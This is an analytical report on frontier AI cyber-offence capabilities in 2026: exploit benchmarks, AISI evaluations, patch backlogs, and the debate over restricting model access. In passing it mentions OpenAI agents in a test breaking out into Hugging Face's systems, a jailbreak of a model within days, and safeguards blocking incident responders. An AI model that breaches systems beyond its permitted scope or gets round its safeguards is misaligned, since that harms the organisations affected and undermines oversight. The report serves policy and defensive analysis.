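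Even rich organizations find the repairs disruptive. November's computer outages affected Microsoft 365, United and Delta airlines, JPMorgan Chase and others. Government officials said that neither criminals nor hostile states had caused them, and the Council on Foreign Relations article attributes them to efforts to patch flaws that AI had found. Preventing a serious attack is well worth a cancelled flight, but the outages show that downstream defence also does some harm.

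By September, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) had changed part of their view. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, they wrote that they had underestimated how quickly abilities could improve in areas such as cybersecurity, and had been too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions. They now thought AI agents might soon make widespread attacks possible and that this justified urgent action. They also called for more investment in AI control, meaning methods that limit what an agent can do even if it misbehaves.

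Control is a significant addition because developers have to do much of it themselves. In 2025, Kapoor and Narayanan argued that the main protection against both misbehaving AI and human attackers lay downstream. OpenAI's models then broke into Hugging Face from inside a company that could have contained them. This weakens the claim that downstream defences are enough, but not the argument that a well-defended target is safer against any attacker, human or AI. Kapoor and Narayanan also say the incidents fit the gradual change they expected, since the agents' behaviour became widely known while the agents were still far from causing serious harm.

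### The charge of exaggeration

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, wrote "Mythos drama = BS from self-delusion". According to Telecomlive's *Meta’s most-popular former employee and father of AI Yann LeCun*, he was replying to a claim by the security company AISLE that smaller, cheaper models could reproduce much of Anthropic's analysis. He had also attacked Anthropic's November 2025 report of a largely automated spying campaign. The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* describes his view that companies like Anthropic use dubious studies to win rules that would disadvantage open models.

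The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reports a more practical complaint about the same report, from a security consultant who objected that Anthropic had given defenders no indicators of compromise. These are traces, such as network addresses or malicious files, that let other organizations check whether the same intruder has reached them. Publishing some would have helped potential victims and let outsiders test part of Anthropic's account.

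The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus was also mainly concerned with verification. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, he guessed that the model was "probably not as bad as they say". He quoted a friend in cybersecurity who did not doubt some of the results but wanted to know the test conditions and how much people had helped. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that Anthropic had given only about 50 organizations access, so few outsiders could find out. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, added that the ability was not new, because Anthropic had already reported that its previous model found over 500 zero-days.

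A company's stake in a claim is a reason to check it, but not evidence that it is false. Anthropic would benefit from publishing impressive results whether or not they were accurate, but it also gave up sales by withholding the model. The charge of exaggeration is therefore strongest against claims that outsiders can't test, such as the total number of serious flaws. LeCun and Marcus were both suspicious, but LeCun feared that exaggerated claims would lead to bad regulation, while Marcus wanted government oversight because the public can't tell real warnings from advertising.

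Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, answered the charge, though he was "50/50" on whether people had overstated the model's abilities. He noted that Firefox's security fixes rose from 25 in January to 423 in April, and attributed 271 of the April fixes to Mythos Preview and the software used to direct it. He also cited the hashes that Anthropic had published, since the company would lose credibility if it could not back them up. But he withdrew his earlier claim that Mythos Preview could break into almost any computer on Earth. He explained that a model that finds a major flaw in every operating system cannot necessarily combine enough flaws to break in.

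Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company with access to Mythos Preview, tested the model's ability to combine flaws. Mythos Preview could join several minor bugs into one serious exploit. Other frontier models, run with the same supporting software, found a fair number of the same bugs but stopped before turning them into a working attack. If this result is typical, LeCun was partly right about finding flaws but missed the advance in exploiting them.

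Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* describes how quickly others caught up with Anthropic's model. A Prague company reproduced the few capabilities outsiders could verify, using a much smaller and cheaper model with more sophisticated supporting software. This supports the charge that Anthropic made its model sound too exceptional. It also makes the danger look greater, because restricting one model gives less protection if cheaper ones can do the same work.

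Events since July have made it harder to dismiss the whole subject as marketing. In *The first known runaway AI agent*, Alderson pointed out that Hugging Face disclosed the breach of its systems five days before OpenAI did, which counts against some commentators' view that it was a publicity stunt. September's RSA results are even easier to check, because anyone can multiply the published factors and compare the result with the challenge number.

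The charge is stronger as a criticism of how companies interpret events. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026) accepted that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face but argued that self-serving hype about the breach was steering regulators towards the wrong fixes. In October, *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026) compared AI companies' warnings to thirty years of failed predictions of cyber catastrophe, and complained that news media treat serious people's worry as evidence in itself. A month later, *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that AI's boosters and fiercest critics agreed that cyber disruption would become a normal part of life. Their agreement is weaker evidence if both groups rely on the same few company reports.

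Thirty years of failed predictions are a reason to be cautious about the next one, although earlier forecasters were not describing software that could write its own exploits. According to the Axios report that Lawson criticized, the companies now expect a major AI catastrophe within six to twelve months of October 2026, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water.

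## The view that defenders gain most from wide access

If a serious AI-enabled attack could come within a year, it matters who can use the strongest models in the meantime. In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organizations. Supporters of wider access think this leaves most defenders worse off, because capable attackers will eventually get a similar model, while a hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software gains little from a model that only large companies can use.

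The disagreement is about the attack-defence balance, which is whether attackers or defenders gain more when both have the same technology. Lohn (2025) reviewed the literature in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* and collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, so the answer probably depends on practical details, such as how quickly people fix software.

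### Why the same model might help defenders more

A software company can search its code for flaws before release, when no attacker has seen it. If it finds one later, a single fix can protect every customer, whereas an attacker has to break into each victim separately. The company also has the source code and staff who know what the program is supposed to do. Someone attacking closed-source software such as Windows usually has only the compiled version, which is harder to read.

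In *Secure Everything*, the pseudonymous commentator xlr8harder argues that deployed software contains an "enormous but finite" number of exploitable bugs, so routine AI audits could remove most of the ones that matter. That works only if developers remove flaws faster than they add them. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a 2026 report from the Washington policy institute CSIS, cites warnings from some experts that over 10% of AI-generated code introduces new vulnerabilities.

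Supporters of wide access usually cite fuzzers as a precedent. Fuzzers became standard defensive tools largely because anyone could run them, although people once feared they would mostly help attackers. If only 50 organizations had been allowed to use them, most open-source projects would have had to do without. But a maintainer who learned of a crash at the same time as an attacker could often fix it before the attacker had written an exploit, and a model that also writes the exploit removes much of that head start.

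*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that defenders need models that can attack as well as find bugs. Skilled human testers are scarce, and older automated tools only follow fixed rules to check for known flaws. Attackers can strip the safety training from an open-weight model and use it on niche or custom systems that nobody previously thought worth attacking. The owners of those systems therefore need an agent that can probe them first, the paper argues.

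Willison (2026) relayed Drew Breunig's observation that, in tests at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Mythos Preview did better the more the testers spent on running it. Security may therefore also depend on whether defenders spend more than attackers on searching for vulnerabilities. Unpaid maintainers would then be at a disadvantage because, unlike Microsoft, they cannot outspend a criminal gang.

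### Refusals also stop defenders

In April, Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, urged Anthropic to release Mythos Preview to everyone, with strong refusals. He thought that keeping a powerful model for internal use only was risky, and that a developer learns much more about a model by releasing it. He suggested that Anthropic begin with a version that refused too many cyber requests, or one that passed risky requests to a weaker model, as OpenAI had done with its coding tool Codex.

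Anthropic later did something similar with Fable. According to Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Fable is more likely than Mythos to refuse to turn a flaw into a working attack. But refusals can fail, and Schneier on Security reported that people jailbroke Fable 5 within days. A critic can also argue that maintainers of the most important software should get access to such a model before everyone else.

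Barak's proposal also helps defenders less than it first seems to. If a model refuses cyber requests, a hospital can use it to write software but not to test its own network. His argument supports wide access to the model but doesn't settle who should have access to its security skills.

Hugging Face ran into this problem in July, while investigating the intrusion by OpenAI's models. Its staff sent the attack logs to hosted frontier models for analysis, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face complained that these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". It then analysed the logs with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which it ran on its own machines. OpenAI had reduced its models' refusals for the test that led to the intrusion, so the attacking models were less restricted than the ones Hugging Face first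 tried. Willison thought this made the strongest case yet that "the imbalance of model availability" was hurting software security.

This is one case, and the refusals slowed Hugging Face's investigation without stopping it. A vetted account might have solved the problem, since Anthropic already lifts certain safeguards for security professionals it has checked. But a company without one may not want to apply in the middle of an attack.

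*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) distinguishes the time sophisticated attackers need to get an adequate substitute for a withheld model from the time and money defenders need to get one they can legally use. Attackers can use any channel, including theft. If withholding a model delays a foreign intelligence agency by three months and a water company by two years, it may do more harm than good. The paper concludes that current evidence does not settle how long either delay is.

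### How quickly a fix becomes an exploit

A patch can also help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. Deriving an exploit from a patch used to be slow, specialized work. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, 16 of 25 patched flaws took a month or more to exploit.

Xiao, Abbott and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested how much models shorten that time. For *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, they used 18 security fixes for the part of Firefox that runs code from web pages. Each model received the code change, the name of the component, Mozilla's severity rating, and versions of the program from before and after the fix. The models had no internet access.

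The first task was to crash the old version without crashing the new one, which shows that the model has found the right flaw. The second was to turn the crash into an exploit that could read a secret from a file that web page code should not be able to reach. The team then ran a harder test on 21 flaws in the Windows kernel. The models had to work from compiled files because Microsoft does not publish the source code. A full exploit in this test had to give an ordinary account complete control of the machine.

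| | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox: flaws it could use to cause a crash (of 18) | 14 | 11 |
| Firefox: working exploits | 8 | 2 |
| Windows: flaws it could use to cause a crash (of 21) | 18 | 15 |
| Windows: working exploits | 8 | 0 |

Mythos Preview caused its first Firefox crash in about 12 minutes and had its first working exploit in just under an hour. All eight Firefox exploits took roughly 12 hours. The Windows exploits cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each. Mythos Preview was also more consistent than Opus 4.8. When the team ran 50 trials on each Firefox flaw, Mythos Preview caused the crash every time for seven of the flaws, while Opus 4.8 did so for one.

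The Firefox results are especially bad for defenders because Mozilla develops its browser in public. The median fix in the study had been visible in the source code for 19 days before Mozilla released it to users. An attacker who watched the code could have had an exploit more than two weeks before ordinary users could install the fix, and the patch gap begins only after that release.

The Windows results also cast doubt on the common practice of using Microsoft's exploitability ratings to decide what to fix first. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview crashed the system through 13 of those, and it took full control through one rated "Exploitation Unlikely". The ratings reflect what human attackers find difficult, so a company that relies on them may put off some urgent repairs.

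The tests omitted much of what a real attack requires. The Firefox exploits worked against one component, not the whole browser, and the Windows exploits require an attacker who already has an account on the machine. As in Anthropic's April tests, the model did not have to choose a victim or avoid detection. Mythos Preview exploited fewer than half of the flaws in each test, so the results don't fully support Xiao and colleagues' conclusion that one person can now turn a month's patches into exploits in an afternoon. Like Anthropic's April result on known Linux flaws, they do show that a step that often took experts weeks can now take hours.

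It also gives some support to restricting access. Opus 4.8, which is publicly available, produced only two exploits in the study, both with its safeguards off. Releasing Mythos Preview without restrictions in June would have given attackers something they could not get from Anthropic's public models.

### An exploit on day 2

Suppose a company releases a fix, and every 14 days half of the machines that still need it install it. After *t* days, the share of machines without the fix is (1/2)^(t/14). An exploit ready on day 14 could affect 50% of the machines, while one ready on day 2 could affect about 91%. WannaCry, ransomware that spread across the world in 2017, struck 59 days after Microsoft released its fix. On this schedule, only about 5% of machines would still have been unpatched by then.

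An exploit that arrives on day 2 instead of day 14 comes seven times sooner, but it less than doubles the average time that a machine spends without the fix while an exploit exists, from about 10 days to about 18. Defenders could bring the average back down to about 10 days by patching somewhat faster, so that half of the remaining unpatched machines install the fix every 8 days instead of every 14.

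This helps most against a gang that attacks its victims one at a time, because total exposure matters most there. Against malware that spreads everywhere at once, the share of machines vulnerable on the first day matters more. For the vulnerable share to be back at 50% on day 2, half of all machines would have to install the fix within two days.

That is faster than some well-run organizations manage. Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that installs updates automatically, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of enrolled devices, and forces a restart only on day 11. Xiao and colleagues consider this on the faster side of current practice. Patching in real organizations also does not follow a smooth curve. Most machines may update within a week while a few never do, and an attacker needs to find only one of those.

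### The repair backlog

All of this assumes that a fix exists. By April, software maintainers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws Mythos Preview had found. Anthropic has since published running totals from its search for flaws in open-source software. The table combines its May figures, some of which Openwall (2026) reproduced at the time, with its November figures (Anthropic, 2026).

| | 22 May | 2 November |
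|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |
| Patched, as a share of those found | 0.4% | 1.7% |

The patched share of reported flaws has doubled, but reports arrived more than six times as fast as patches over these months, so the number of reported flaws without a patch rose from about 1,500 to about 4,500. The comparison is slightly rough because the November figures cover all of Anthropic's models and because the company no longer counts many reports that turned out to be duplicates, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026).

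In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers normally get before details become public, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and many maintainers were overloaded. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) still found "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic would not release the details.

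The 90-day explanation is much weaker now that every report from May is more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those first 1,596 reports, maintainers would have fixed only about 39% of them. The true figure is probably lower, since some patches must have gone to later reports. Silent fixes may explain part of the difference, but the main reason seems to be that maintainers are overloaded. Some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

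The 12% figure probably makes matters look somewhat worse than they are. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without an outside check, so some may be false alarms, and the total includes minor flaws. But a patch counts as soon as maintainers release it, even if no one has installed it.

Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* describes software security as a race with four stages: detection, verification, coordination and getting the patch to users. So far AI has sped up detection far more than the rest. By November, outside firms had reviewed only about one in six of the possible flaws Anthropic had found, although 94% of those they reviewed were real. Hugging Face argues that open projects are more robust because they spread the work across a community, while a closed product depends on one company. That may be true of the Linux kernel, which has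 a dedicated security team, but many smaller projects have very few people to share the work.

Companies have repaired their own code much faster, as Mozilla did with its 271 Firefox fixes. Anthropic sells a tool, Claude Security, that searches a customer's code and suggests fixes. In its first three weeks, customers used it with Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. That is over three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched by November in response to Anthropic's reports, although the customers' flaws may have been less serious.

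This is probably the best evidence for wide access. Opus 4.7, a weaker model that any business customer could use, led to more repairs when code owners used it than Mythos Preview did when outsiders used it and had to report the flaws they found. But it also suggests that most defenders do not need the strongest model yet. The models they already have can find more flaws than defenders can fix.

### How long restricted access helps

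Restricting a model gives defenders time only while attackers lack a similar one. Anthropic's lead over other American companies was short. By 30 April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had scored 71.4% on AISI's expert-level cyber tasks, against 68.6% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) cites this result to argue that restrictions give defenders time against particular exploits for particular products, but much less against cyber capabilities in general.

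Developers cannot restrict an open-weight model after releasing it, so the lag between the best closed models and the best open ones is a better guide to how long restrictions help. Estimates of this lag mostly fall between four and eight months, but they measure different things.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety organization, used 291 hacking tasks to estimate AI models' time horizons, meaning the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes 50% of the time. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, reports that the horizon of the best models has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, open models also trail closed ones by about 5.7 months. Together, these figures imply that an open model can handle tasks about half as long as the best closed model. The study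 came out just before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so it does not cover the jump in capability that caused most of the alarm.

In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier. On cyber ranges, it got about as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. The ranges include a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI considers the range result weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than short tasks.

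Open models are also cheaper to run. AISI estimated that a full attempt at a cyber range cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $46 with GLM-5.2, an open model. The open models' safeguards did little to impede the tests.

It warned that its July figures did not show how soon open models would match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Later that month, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 produced no full exploits for 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine, while the best models averaged 20. On the 32-step range, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

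But Kimi K3 completed the whole range once in ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. The lag therefore depends on whether we measure it to an open model's first success or to reliable success. The first success may matter more to a criminal who can tolerate nine failures.

In August, four months after the announcement of Mythos Preview, Z.ai warned that its new model, GLM-5.3, was very good at finding and exploiting flaws. The company said it would therefore delay releasing the weights for two weeks while it improved its safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) described the model as close to American ones. However, a developer's warning about its own model is weaker evidence than a government test.

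Other estimates concern different questions. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* gives a figure for general ability, of which hacking is only a part. CSIS wrote in mid-2026 that most assessments suggested China either already had models with these cyber abilities or would have them in slightly under a year. That estimate covers the whole country, whose government may have unreleased models, and CSIS says the timing is difficult to estimate.

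If AISI's figure of a four-to-seven-month lag for open models also holds for Mythos Preview, open models should have reached its April level between August and November 2026. The Kimi K3 results suggest that they reach it late in that range or after it. Either way, most of the time that Anthropic gained by restricting the model has probably passed. By November, maintainers had patched about one in eight of the reported flaws in open-source software.

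### What defenders need in order to come out ahead

A simple calculation shows how the balance could change. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. Its owner and an attacker use equally good AI models, so each has the same chance, *p*, of finding any given flaw. The owner repairs a share *r* of the flaws it finds before the attacker can use them. If the two searches are independent, the attacker ends up with, on average, 100 × *p* × (1 − *rp*) usable flaws.

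| Chance of finding each flaw | Usable flaws if the owner repairs everything it finds | Usable flaws if it repairs 12% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 47 |
| 90% | 9 | 80 |
| 99% | 1 | 87 |

Even if both sides always have the same model, better models help the attacker at first and the owner later when the owner repairs everything it finds, which is the dangerous transition many experts expect. If the owner repairs less than half of what it finds, the transition never ends, and every improvement in the models leaves the attacker with more usable flaws.

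Open-source maintainers as a group currently look closer to the right-hand column, and companies such as Mozilla closer to the middle one. The model behind these columns is slightly too pessimistic, because copies of an AI model tend to find the same flaws. An owner who repairs those flaws removes the ones an attacker with a similar AI model would have found.

In the short run, defenders gain more than attackers only if they can repair flaws about as fast as models find them and install most fixes within days. Access to a model helps with the repairs if defenders also have people who can write and check patches. This supports wide access to models that find and fix flaws, and access to exploit-writing models for defenders who have a use for them. The case for releasing exploit-writing models to everyone is much weaker, because attackers can use an exploit immediately and most defenders cannot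 yet keep up with the repairs.

The case for this view is stronger in the long run, but it depends on developers finding nearly all serious flaws before release and adding few new ones. Xiao and colleagues recommend rewriting critical components in languages such as Rust, which prevent many memory errors, and adding protections that block whole classes of exploit. Anthropic expects Mythos-class models to make software far more secure after a risky interim period.

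Some systems may stay in that interim for decades. Industrial control systems, medical devices and internet-connected appliances often have fixed maintenance windows, firmware that only the manufacturer can change, or a requirement to run without interruption. If a machine never gets a patch, it makes little difference whether an exploit takes two hours or two months to write, but the lower price does matter. An attacker who might not have paid an expert for weeks of work on an obscure pump controller might well pay $2,000.

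CSIS expects power plants, water utilities and small businesses to lag because they often lack money, urgency and technical expertise. Small businesses can reduce the problem by moving their data to cloud services, where a large provider handles much of the security, but a water utility still has to protect the old computers that run its pumps.

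## What capability tests show, and whether they carry over to defended systems

How much a water utility should worry about a new model depends partly on whether the model's test scores carry over to defended networks. Testers mostly use capture-the-flag puzzles, exploit benchmarks and cyber ranges, each of which covers a different part of an attack. For most of 2026, the published results came from targets with few of the defences a well-run company would have.

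### Capture-the-flag puzzles

AISI grades its puzzles from beginner to expert level. Before April 2025, no model could complete an expert one. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that a year later, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. In AISI's later comparison with GPT-5.5, Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, so a gap of a few points between two models is weak evidence that one is more capable.

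Scores have risen similarly on Cybench, a public set of 40 puzzles from professional competitions. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for developers, reports in *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* that the best score rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. By June 2026, Epoch AI considered the set nearly useless for comparing the best models, because Mythos Preview had reached the top of the scale.

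Some of this rise could come from models memorizing published solutions, so Irregular also keeps a private set of tasks. On the hardest of these, models scored near zero until mid-2025 and about 60% by late autumn, which suggests that most of the improvement is real.

A puzzle gives the model information that an attacker lacks, namely that a weakness exists and that the material supplied is enough to find it. In late 2025, Irregular found that models often wrote correct commands but had trouble keeping to a plan over thousands of steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes much the same problems. A model could therefore solve most of Cybench and still be unable to carry out an intrusion on its own.

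### Exploit benchmarks

An exploit benchmark starts from a real flaw, usually a known one, and measures how far a model gets in exploiting it. Anthropic's April results came from its own tests, but two academic benchmarks appeared within weeks. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) described how Anthropic's models did on both.

ExploitBench, by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, uses 41 patched flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs code from web pages. The model receives a vulnerable version and the fix, so the benchmark tests N-day exploitation. Lee and Brumley divide the work into 16 abilities, from triggering the flaw to running any code the attacker chooses, and software checks each one. V8's own sandbox, which limits what a flaw in V8 can reach, stays on.

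Every model could trigger the flaws, but they differed in the later steps. Mythos Preview reached the top of the scale for 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did so in the standard setup, although one did for two flaws with proprietary supporting software. For one flaw, Mythos Preview used a plan that Lee had once discussed with another researcher and dismissed as too complex. Neither had published it, so the model was probably not copying a known exploit. Anthropic ran its own models on the benchmark, but Lee and Brumley checked the results and transcripts.

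ExploitGym covers more software with fewer defences. It contains 898 patched flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and a range of open-source programs. The model gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and has two hours to write an exploit. For the main results, the testers turned off standard security protections. Mythos Preview wrote working exploits for 157 flaws and Opus 4.6 for 15. The benchmark's developers told Epoch AI that only 60–70% of the flaws allow a full exploit even with the protections off, so Mythos Preview succeeded on roughly a quarter of the flaws that can be fully exploited.

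Mythos Preview also reached the protected data in 69 other cases by using a different flaw from the one in its instructions. ExploitGym counts those as failures because it measures whether a model can exploit a particular flaw, but they would be just as useful to an attacker.

Anthropic's own SCONE-bench tests models on smart contracts, programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. The updated version has 12 contracts with exploits reported since January 2026, after the training data of all the tested models ended. The model has to find the flaw itself and steal the funds in a simulation. Given eight attempts at each contract, Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit all 12. It took a simulated $35 million, while the next best model took about $20 million. Cheng and colleagues calculate that the simulated takings of Anthropic's best models have recently doubled every 0.7 months. That is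 a poor measure of skill, because exploiting one more contract can add millions to the total. But the simulation is unusually close to a real theft, because a smart contract's code is often public and a thief would attack the same code that the model saw.

The two academic benchmarks don't test whether a model can find a flaw, and all three leave out most of what happens before and after the exploit. Even the top score on ExploitBench means controlling only about one browser tab, and an attacker would usually need another exploit to reach the rest of the computer.

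These benchmarks have also become outdated quickly. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's autumn model GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. Either the recent flaws are harder or the model had learned something about the old ones in training. The lower score is probably the better guide to how the model would do against a newly released patch. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, compared with about 17% for Mythos Preview in the spring, although the two tests may have used different time limits.

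### AISI's time horizons

A success rate can't rise above 100%, so AISI also converts its puzzle results into human working time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains the method. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the puzzles, and experts estimated how long the rest would take. AISI then uses the way a model's success rate varies with task length to estimate the length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time.

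Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a time horizon of 16 minutes, meaning it would succeed 80% of the time on similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. This 80% standard is stricter than the 50% standard Lyptus Research used, so the two organizations' horizons are not directly comparable.

AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. This lets it compare old and new models under the same conditions, but it understates what the newest models can do, because they gain the most from longer attempts. AISI's cyber ranges allow 100 million tokens, and the best models were still improving at that limit.

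If a horizon starts at *H*₀ and doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it is

*H*(*t*) = *H*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*)

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. At that rate, a 16-minute horizon would grow to about 45 minutes after one year and about two hours after two. By February 2026, AISI had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which would bring the same horizon to about 94 minutes after one year and about nine hours after two.

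The February estimate does not depend much on any single model, since it stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever one is left out. Results on general software tasks from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, imply a similar figure of 4.2 months. That agreement supports the argument that hacking skill follows from coding skill.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded what the puzzles could measure. The longest puzzle takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take 8 hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same for five, and for the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. Because the models hardly ever failed, AISI can't estimate how long a puzzle would have to be for their success rate to fall to 80%. It can say that both models were well ahead of the trend, but not by how much.

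Going from 16 minutes to 12 hours takes about five and a half doublings, or a little over two years at the February rate. But Mythos Preview reached the end of the suite less than a year after Sonnet 4.5 came out. Six puzzles are too few for a precise estimate, and AISI has timed only a few people on them. The puzzles may also suit AI models unusually well. AISI said it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one.

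### Simulated networks without defenders

Cyber ranges are the tests that most closely resemble a whole attack. AISI's first two are The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a company network, and Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. AISI tested an early version of Mythos Preview in April and a stronger version soon afterwards. The table includes a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate behind each result.

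| Range | Model | Completed | True success rate could be |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |

With only ten attempts, the completion rates are too uncertain to rank the models. A model with a true success rate of 60% would succeed three or fewer times in about one of every 18 sets of ten attempts. The average number of steps completed is a better way to compare models because it also counts progress made in failed attempts. The early version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

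One success is enough to show that a model can complete an attack, so these results are good evidence that by spring 2026 a model could carry out a long attack without help, at least in a simulation. They also came from a government institute that does not sell models, which partly answers the complaint that outsiders had to take Anthropic's word.

The simulation made the attack easier than it would be against a well-defended network. The model began with access to the network, so it didn't have to break in from outside or trick an employee. No defenders were watching, the networks had little defensive software, and the model was not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had gained access, but AISI could not say for sure how the model would do against well-defended ones.

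Failures on a range also need careful interpretation. The early version of Mythos Preview never finished Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the simulation, so the result provides little evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. The later version completed the range in three of ten attempts.

### Whether 2026 was a jump

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a single index that mostly measures exploit development, and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. It found that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. If the trend had held, a model with its score would have appeared around November 2026 instead of April. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

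Epoch AI gives two reasons why some people had concluded that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about equal. Some tests used the early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and several of the older benchmarks were too easy for both models to show a difference. Much of the gap in the index comes from ExploitBench, ExploitGym, SCONE-bench and AISI's ranges. Anthropic ran its own models on the first three, but AISI's ranges give some independent support for the gap.

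Vulnerability discovery is harder to assess because no benchmark for finding flaws in source code was still difficult enough to test the best models. Epoch AI instead counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 organizations publicly recorded. The count was about 2.4 times the 2025 baseline in April and 3.6 times in May.

The timing fits both the release of Mythos Preview and a surge in spending. Anthropic had offered Project Glasswing participants up to $100 million in model use, and OpenAI had started its own programme. A company that suddenly runs an older model on all its code will also find many more flaws. The counts therefore show that AI-assisted searching can find many flaws, but not how many required Mythos Preview.

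Results from curl, a widely used program for transferring data, suggest that earlier models had already found most of the findable flaws in some software. Curl's maintainers had reportedly run several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview, which found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview did notably better than the earlier tools. However, curl is one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, so there may have been little left for any tool to find, and the result may not apply to less-checked software such as a hospital's booking system.

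AISLE, whose claim LeCun had taken up, reported that even some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. That is a reason not to treat those flaws as proof of a unique ability. But a flaw can be much easier to recognize when someone has already narrowed down where to look. A model searching a large program also has to dismiss thousands of harmless lines that look suspicious.

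A comparison by XBOW, a company that builds AI tools for testing security, measures discovery more directly. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when it could read the source code. If Opus 4.6 missed 100 flaws, Mythos Preview would miss about 58, or about 45 with the source code. The improvement is clear but much smaller than in exploit development, where Opus 4.6 often scored close to zero.

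Epoch AI thinks the practical improvement in finding flaws was mostly that models raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious. This matters a lot to maintainers with a backlog of reports to check. Writing a working exploit is one of the best ways to confirm that a flaw is real, so models' progress in writing exploits probably explains some of their progress in finding flaws.

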